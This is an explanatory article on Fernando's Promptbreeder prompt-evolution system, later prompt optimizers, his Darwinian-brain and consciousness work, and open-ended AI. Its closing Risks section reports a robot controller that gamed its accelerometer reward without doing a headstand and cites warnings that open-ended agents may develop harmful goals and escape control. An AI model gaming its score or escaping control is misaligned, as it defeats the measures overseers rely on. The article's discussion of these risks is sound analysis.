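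Some evolved prompts make no sense. When units carried worked examples, the examples accounted for most of the performance, and selection put little pressure on the task-prompts. The task-prompts for AddSub drifted to "The mutant" and "mutant". A unit that translated English into German with 87 percent accuracy had a line of machine code as its second task-prompt.

### Does it improve its own method of improvement?

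Good task-prompts don't show that the mutation-prompts improved, because selection could find good task-prompts even if the mutation-prompts never changed. Fernando and his co-authors point instead to the success rates of the operators. Zero-order hyper-mutation produced a better offspring 42 percent of the time, and direct mutation only 12 percent. But zero-order hyper-mutation discards the inherited mutation-prompt and writes a new one from scratch, so its success is evidence that fresh and varied instructions help, and little evidence that mutation-prompts get better from one generation to the next. First-order hyper-mutation, which builds on the inherited mutation-prompt, succeeded 23 percent of the time, slightly less often than listing a unit's best ancestors. Some of these successes must also be luck, because a prompt with a true accuracy of 80 percent will typically score about 4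 points too high or too low on 100 random questions.

Mutation-prompts also have little time to evolve. After each generation, half the units are unchanged winners and half are mutated copies of them, so a line of descent goes through roughly 10 to 15 mutations in 20 to 30 generations. If the nine operators are equally likely, only one or two of those mutations will be first-order hyper-mutations. Selection also acts on a mutation-prompt only indirectly, through the scores of the task-prompts in the same unit.

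The most successful mutation-prompts from a GSM8K run are consistent with this. Fernando and colleagues list six, and the best, with a success rate of 24 percent, is "Please summarise and improve the following instruction". Apart from the spelling, this is H, which the researchers wrote. Another is almost word for word from the starting list of 56, and two more are versions of "A list of 100 hints". Only the remaining two, which ask for simpler instructions, look like products of evolution.

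The researchers also ran ablations, in which they removed one part of the system at a time. These runs had populations of only 10 and lasted only 200 evaluations. According to the 2024 version, removing hyper-mutation lowered the population's average fitness by 3.3 points across the eight benchmarks. Most of that drop came from StrategyQA, which lost 16.4 points. The other seven lost 1.5 on average, and SingleEq improved. Starting from the plain problem description instead of reworded versions lowered fitness by 8.7 points on average, and was the most harmful change on every benchmark except StrategyQA. Starting every unit with the same handwritten mutation-prompt, instead of a random one from the list, raised fitness on GSM8K by 4.8 points.

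Such small runs may underestimate hyper-mutation, which needs time to take effect, and they measure average fitness in training, not the accuracy of the best prompt on new questions. But a separate test on ETHOS had a similar result. With the vague description "Solve the Problem", the full system scored 81.6 percent. Without hyper-mutation and both sources of initial variety, it scored 68.7, and restoring hyper-mutation raised that only to 70.4. Removing only the Lamarckian operator from the full system lowered the score to 64.6. Hyper-mutation probably helps a little, but most of Promptbreeder's advantage seems to come from varied starting prompts and ordinary selection.

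### What later optimizers kept

Accounts of the field usually emphasize the mutation-prompts. *ReflectivePrompt* (2025) describes hyper-mutation as Promptbreeder's key innovation, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) lists mutation-prompts as a key feature. A textbook chapter, *Synergies with Generative AI*, claims that the recursive process ensures the system becomes more effective over time, but the ablations don't support a claim that strong.

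Most other optimizers do not evolve mutation-prompts. OPRO, introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), uses a single elaborate instruction to generate new prompts. EvoPrompt, also from 2023, starts with prompts written by people and gives the model a fixed instruction to combine two of them and mutate the result. According to the textbook chapter, the better version of EvoPrompt improved GPT-3.5's scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks by 3.5 percent on average and by up to 25 percent on single tasks. *Tournament of Prompts* (2025) also uses a handwritten mutation instruction. Even a baseline called "PromptBreeder" in *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) picks at random from three fixed instructions, so it does not test the original's unusual feature, evolving the mutation-prompts.

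*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) comes closest to an independent test. It compares Promptbreeder with PromptQuine, a method that evolves prompts by pruning words from worked examples. The task was to reverse the sentiment of reviews, with a joint score for content, style and fluency. On Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, Promptbreeder scored 59.1, PromptQuine 61.0 and plain worked examples 54.4. On the much older GPT-2, Promptbreeder scored 10.2 and PromptQuine 33.3. The results support the claim that Promptbreeder improves on unoptimized prompts, but the task is very different from the maths problems on which Promptbreeder did best.

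*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has a language model work out what went wrong with a prompt and rewrite it, rather than varying it blindly. The model reads a record of the prompt's use, including feedback such as error messages. The instruction for diagnosing and rewriting prompts stays fixed. GEPA keeps any prompt that gets the best score on at least one training example, even if its average score is mediocre. This preserves diversity, and on four tasks it gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always built on the best prompt so far.

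Across six tasks, including competition maths and questions whose answers draw on several documents, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2 and that of Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9. It used about 3,900 attempts at questions per task, whereas a typical Promptbreeder run uses 100,000 to 200,000. These counts are only roughly comparable, because the tasks differ and Agrawal and colleagues did not test Promptbreeder.

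A later system also tries to improve the improver, but in a different way. Tao, Wu and Wong (2026), in *SePO*, call Promptbreeder their closest precedent but object that nothing evolves H, so a person still sets the top level by hand. Their "prompt agent", a language model with its own prompt, rewrites both that prompt and the prompts of other agents. The program scores each new version of the prompt agent's own prompt by how much it improves the others. SePO therefore selects directly for the ability to improve prompts, which Promptbreeder does not.

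With DeepSeek-V3.2 answering the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prompt agent, SePO raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 71.9 percent with a handwritten prompt to 76.4. Without self-improvement it still reached 74.9, so about a third of the gain came from the improved prompt agent. Replacing the archive of earlier prompts with a search that always continues from the latest one lowered the average further, to 72.6. *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (2025) uses a simpler method, in which EvoPrompt learns which of several handwritten strategies to use. This raised its average score from 48.4 to 55.7, but choosing the strategies at random gave 53.9. In both systems, as in Promptbreeder, adapting how prompts are varied helps less than having enough variety.

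Whether prompt optimization still helps depends on the model and the task. In *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), OPRO beat step-by-step prompting on GSM8K with the smallest Llama 2 model, but with the largest it scored 28.0 percent, compared with 39.4 for step-by-step prompting. Newer models have less room to improve on school maths. *GREATERPROMPT* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B scored 79.6 percent on GSM8K with step-by-step prompting, and 81.1 and 82.6 with two optimizers. SePO's gain fell from 4.5 points to 2.1 when Tao and colleagues switched to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.6. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), which tests models on questions with missing information, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy from 24.8 to 42.6 percent on one set of questions but by no more than 0.2 points on the other three.

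Companies have nevertheless begun to use evolutionary search on prompts. LinkedIn's customer support system, described in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026), evolves a population of prompts because a single round of manual revision can take weeks. Its developers treat business rules as fixed constraints, and a prompt that breaks one gets a fitness of zero or never enters the selection.

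## What has he said about open-endedness, the mind and the risks of self-improving AI?

At the end of the Promptbreeder paper, Fernando and his four co-authors suggested that human thought might be "a reconfigurable open-ended self-prompting process", though they offered this as only one possible interpretation. Ten years earlier, Fernando had argued on his own that thinking involves evolution among symbols in the brain. He published his views on consciousness in 2025 with two co-authors.

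### The argument for a Darwinian brain

Fernando (2013), in *Design for a Darwinian Brain*, tried to explain how a brain can think an unlimited number of different thoughts. His argument has four steps:

1. Human thought is unlimited and systematic. People understand sentences they have never heard before, and anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog".
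2. This requires a physical symbol system, which builds complex structures from simple parts using rules that depend on the form of the parts. Chemistry works this way. A limited set of atoms can form an unlimited number of molecules, and an atom contributes roughly the same properties to each molecule it joins.
3. A brain cannot find the useful structures by checking every possibility, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. It often can't learn them from examples either, because many causes are hidden. It therefore has to guess.
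4. Natural selection also works by guessing, and its guesses can improve as evolvability increases.

Fernando concluded that a brain in which symbol structures evolve is a promising candidate to explain open-ended thought.

For the second step, he relied on experiments by the psychologist Gary Marcus. Seven-month-old infants who had heard sounds in the pattern ABA could distinguish it from ABB, even when the test sounds were new to them. Marcus concluded that they had learned an abstract rule. For the third and fourth steps, Fernando used the nine-dot puzzle, in which the player must draw four straight lines through all the dots in a three-by-three grid without lifting the pen. He thought, from introspection, that people try several solutions, score them by something like the number of dots covered, and vary the better ones until they get stuck or suddenly see the answer. Introspection is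 weak evidence, and Fernando acknowledged that people may be unable to describe how they score or vary their attempts.

He also proposed that neurons could handle symbols as patterns of spikes travelling along a chain of neurons. A detector neuron would fire only when the spikes arrived with the right timing, and would then write a different pattern into the chain. This amounts to the rule "replace X with Y". If another neuron blocks the detector until a pattern T appears, the rule becomes "replace X with Y when T is present", and a set of such rules can generate a grammar. Neurons could infer one another's rules with occasional errors, which would provide the variation that selection needs.

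In the second part of *Design for a Darwinian Brain*, Fernando, Vasas and Churchill (2013) proposed a language of behaviours that can evolve in a robot, and a measure of fitness for games that the robot invents for itself. The robot would therefore evolve its goals as well as its ways of reaching them.

An unsigned blog post from the project, *Design for a Darwinian Brain Part 1 and Part 2 + Video* (2013), shows how difficult this was in practice. Each behaviour linked a sensor to a motor through a simple learning program. A mutation that changed only the sensor or only the motor usually produced a useless pair, such as a sensor in the right ankle and a motor in the fingers. The author therefore gave each behaviour ten sensors and ten motors, and the robot then improved slightly at a game of maximising its joint angles.

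Churchill, Vasas and colleagues, including Fernando, reported the fullest test in *A Cognitive Architecture made of a Bag of Networks*. They evolved controllers for a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and scored them by how far the robot travelled in five seconds. Over 250 generations, the best distance rose from about 0.3 metres to nearly 0.5, mostly because the robot rocked from side to side more forcefully. The main aim was for the robot to build each new skill on earlier ones. The team wrote that they had not yet achieved this, and that the number of possible networks made evolution extremely difficult.

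### Objections to the argument

Neurons do not multiply, which *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023) identifies as a challenge for any evolutionary account of the brain. The neuronal replicator hypothesis answers this challenge only if the copying it proposes is accurate. Fernando called accuracy a major implementation issue because errors can accumulate faster than selection removes them.

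Language models raise a more serious objection. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, write that ChatGPT "may be said to understand language". ChatGPT learned mainly by gradient descent, and nobody built a symbol system into it. Fernando could reply that training produces something in the network that works like a symbol system. But then gradient descent would have produced it without any evolution among symbols, which undermines the third and fourth steps of his argument. Brains might still work as he proposed, but the abilities he wanted to explain no longer seem to require that process.

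### Thought as self-prompting

Promptbreeder avoids the problem of copying because a computer can copy text perfectly. Its symbols are words, which the language model can already combine. Both projects also deal with insight. Fernando and colleagues wanted the mutation operators to keep changing how the model framed a problem, and they cited research suggesting that people solve insight problems by describing them in new ways.

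The researchers recognised that the analogy with thought is loose. They pointed out that people seem to select among thoughts at several overlapping levels, and that thinking involves images and intonation as well as words. Promptbreeder's results show that selection can improve a model's prompts, but they provide little evidence about whether people think this way.

Fernando returned to the idea in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025), written with Dylan Banarse and Simon Osindero, who had both worked on Promptbreeder. The three adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of autostimulation, in which people steer their own thinking by doing things such as talking to themselves. They cite evidence that children solve problems less well when experimenters stop them from talking to themselves. In 2013, Fernando had looked for symbols that evolve inside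 one brain, but in the later account people first invent symbols to communicate with one another and then use them to think.

### Consciousness

The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "hard problem" for the question of why physical events in the brain come with any experience. His "meta-problem" is the question of why people find this puzzling. Fernando and colleagues try to answer the meta-problem and state that their proposal does not resolve the hard problem.

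They argue that humans evolved a desire to have others understand their inner states, probably because early humans had to cooperate to find food and raise children. This desire led people to invent gestures, pictures and words, which made possible what philosophers call access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report. But words carry much less information than the senses. The researchers estimate that the optic nerve carries about 10 million bits per second, while a reader takes in about 190. They describe this as a difference of two orders of magnitude, but their figures differ by a factor of more than 50,000. No description of red can therefore convey everything about seeing it, and people who badly want to be understood find this frustrating and mysterious.

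Limited bandwidth cannot be the whole explanation, because nobody can describe every drop in a waterfall either, and few people find waterfalls philosophically mysterious. Fernando and his co-authors reply that an explanation normally only has to help people grasp a pattern, but we demand more of explanations of our own experience because we want to be understood. As indirect evidence, they cite infants who become distressed when a parent's face goes still, and a deaf boy, described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had no language at eleven and seemed to long for it. These cases support the idea that people want to communicate, but do not show that this desire causes the philosophical puzzle. A better test would be whether people with a stronger desire to be understood also find consciousness more puzzling.

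*Wanting to be Understood* describes an attempt to build a simple form of this desire into software. Two simulated agents move around a circle. Each receives a signal when it crosses the other agent, a fixed object or the other agent's "shadow", which follows that agent at a set distance. Both agents receive a signal only when they meet directly. The agents showed no overall preference for each other when Fernando and colleagues rewarded curiosity, but they met far more often than they crossed anything else when the reward depended on how strongly each agent's movements influenced the other's.

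In another test, only the first agent earned points when the second was in the correct half of the circle. The second agent cooperated only when the researchers added the social reward, because the first could then reward it by interacting. The researchers described this as a way to "manipulate/guide" the other agent. They had specified by hand which movements counted as influence, and each agent learned to deal with only one partner. The agents also had nothing else to communicate about, so what they did was far simpler than inventing a language.

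The researchers also remarked that ChatGPT does not care enough about being understood to invent a new language. They want to know whether agents with a social reward could invent symbols that support access consciousness, but they do not claim that any existing AI system is conscious.

### What counts as open-ended?

HowTheLightGetsIn says Fernando is particularly interested in open-ended evolution and has a blog about creating artificial artists. His colleague Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of Promptbreeder, defined open-ended systems as those that generate endless sequences of "novel but learnable artifacts" in *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, a 2025 talk at the ICLR conference. An artifact can be anything the system produces, such as an image, a proof or a strategy.

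Rocktäschel had earlier helped to make this idea precise with Edward Hughes and other researchers at Google DeepMind, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). Suppose an observer has seen the first t artifacts and tries to predict a later one, number T. If E(t, T) is the observer's expected error, the system is open-ended for that observer when

Novelty: for every T after t, there is a later T′ with E(t, T′) > E(t, T)

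Learnability: E(t′, T) < E(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

The first condition is that the system eventually produces things that are harder to predict from what the observer has already seen. A program that masters one game and then always plays the same way fails this condition. The second is that seeing more of the sequence always helps the observer predict what comes later. Random noise fails this one, because past noise does not help predict future noise.

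In his talk, Rocktäschel argued that artificial superintelligence requires open-endedness, and that self-improving loops for writing prompts hint at a future where AI makes its own discoveries. Fernando and his colleagues made a more limited statement in the Promptbreeder paper. They looked forward to increasingly open-ended systems that improve themselves through language, but acknowledged that Promptbreeder is much less open-ended than human thought. It changes the wording of its prompts but always uses them in the same fixed procedure.

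Promptbreeder's measure of fitness is also fixed. In this respect it is less ambitious than Fernando's 2013 design for a robot that would invent its own games. The Promptbreeder paper suggests that a later version could use a language model to judge a whole line of thought, or have prompts compete against each other in debates.

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), a paper by another DeepMind researcher, identifies two challenges for a system that improves itself without outside input: getting feedback that reliably separates good results from bad ones, and covering a wide enough range of possibilities. The paper proposes that such systems keep generating new language games, which is close to Fernando's idea for the robot.

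### Systems after Promptbreeder

Two systems from 2025 went beyond changing the wording of prompts. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to evolve computer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 that the best comparable method needed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code of a programming agent, including the code the agent uses to modify itself. It raised the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20 to 50 percent. Because the agent can change how it works, the system is less constrained than Promptbreeder, whose procedure is fixed. In both systems, people still decide how to score the results.

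In 2026, researchers removed the fixed score altogether. They rebuilt Picbreeder, a website where people had evolved images by choosing the ones they found interesting, and replaced the people with AI agents that could interpret images. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the agents kept returning to similar images and made smaller conceptual leaps than people had. Giving the agents different personalities helped considerably, and in some runs their images were about as varied in meaning as those of the human users. But people were still better at noticing a lucky accident and developing it into something new. Removing the goal was not enough to make the search open-ended, because the agents also needed good judgement about which surprises to pursue.

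### Risks

The failures that Fernando and colleagues discuss in the main text of the Promptbreeder paper are failures of search. Prompts can drift away from the problem, so one operator starts afresh. The population can also fill up with near-copies, so the program leaves out prompts that are too similar to others when it lists the population for the model. Fernando and his co-authors do not discuss catastrophic risk there or in their two 2025 papers.

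A fixed fitness function prevents some problems, since Promptbreeder cannot replace accuracy with another goal. It also limits what the system can discover, because selection acts only on what the score measures. But a fixed score can still reward the wrong behaviour. This happened harmlessly in one of Fernando's robot experiments, where Churchill and colleagues tried to evolve headstands by rewarding high readings from an accelerometer in the robot's torso. The best controller pulled the robot's legs far back underneath it and arched its torso towards the vertical, which raised the reading without a headstand. A more capable system could find ways to raise its score that are harder to notice and do more damage.

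Letting a system choose its own goals would remove the fixed target but create other problems. *Position* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. It warns that such agents may become unpredictable, develop harmful goals or unintended behaviour, and escape effective control as they move beyond their original design. It also doubts that existing safety frameworks can deal with these problems, because developers made them for systems that do not keep changing or that have a limited task.

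Jeff Clune, a pioneer of open-ended AI who recently co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, accepts that the risks of self-improving AI are serious but thinks the work should go ahead. He gives three reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He expects superintelligence to bring enormous benefits, such as cures for all diseases. He believes someone will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should take part. He also thinks open-ended methods can make AI safer by automatically finding weaknesses in other models.

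Clune's least convincing argument is that the technology is inevitable. Even if someone will eventually build it, another company could make that happen sooner and leave less time for safety research, which he does not address. His point about finding weaknesses is stronger, because researchers can check whether these methods discover failures that people have missed. But an automated search also needs a reliable way to recognise a failure, so it can have the same problem as any other fitness function.

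Clune and the position paper disagree less than their titles suggest. The paper's main demand is about deployment, while Clune mainly defends research and development, and both want developers to prioritise safety. They differ more over when the safety work should happen. The paper calls for work on the dangers before large-scale deployment, whereas Clune says his company will expand its safety efforts as needed while the technology becomes more powerful. Clune's approach depends on developers noticing in time that they need to do more, which is difficult with systems designed to produce things nobody predicted.
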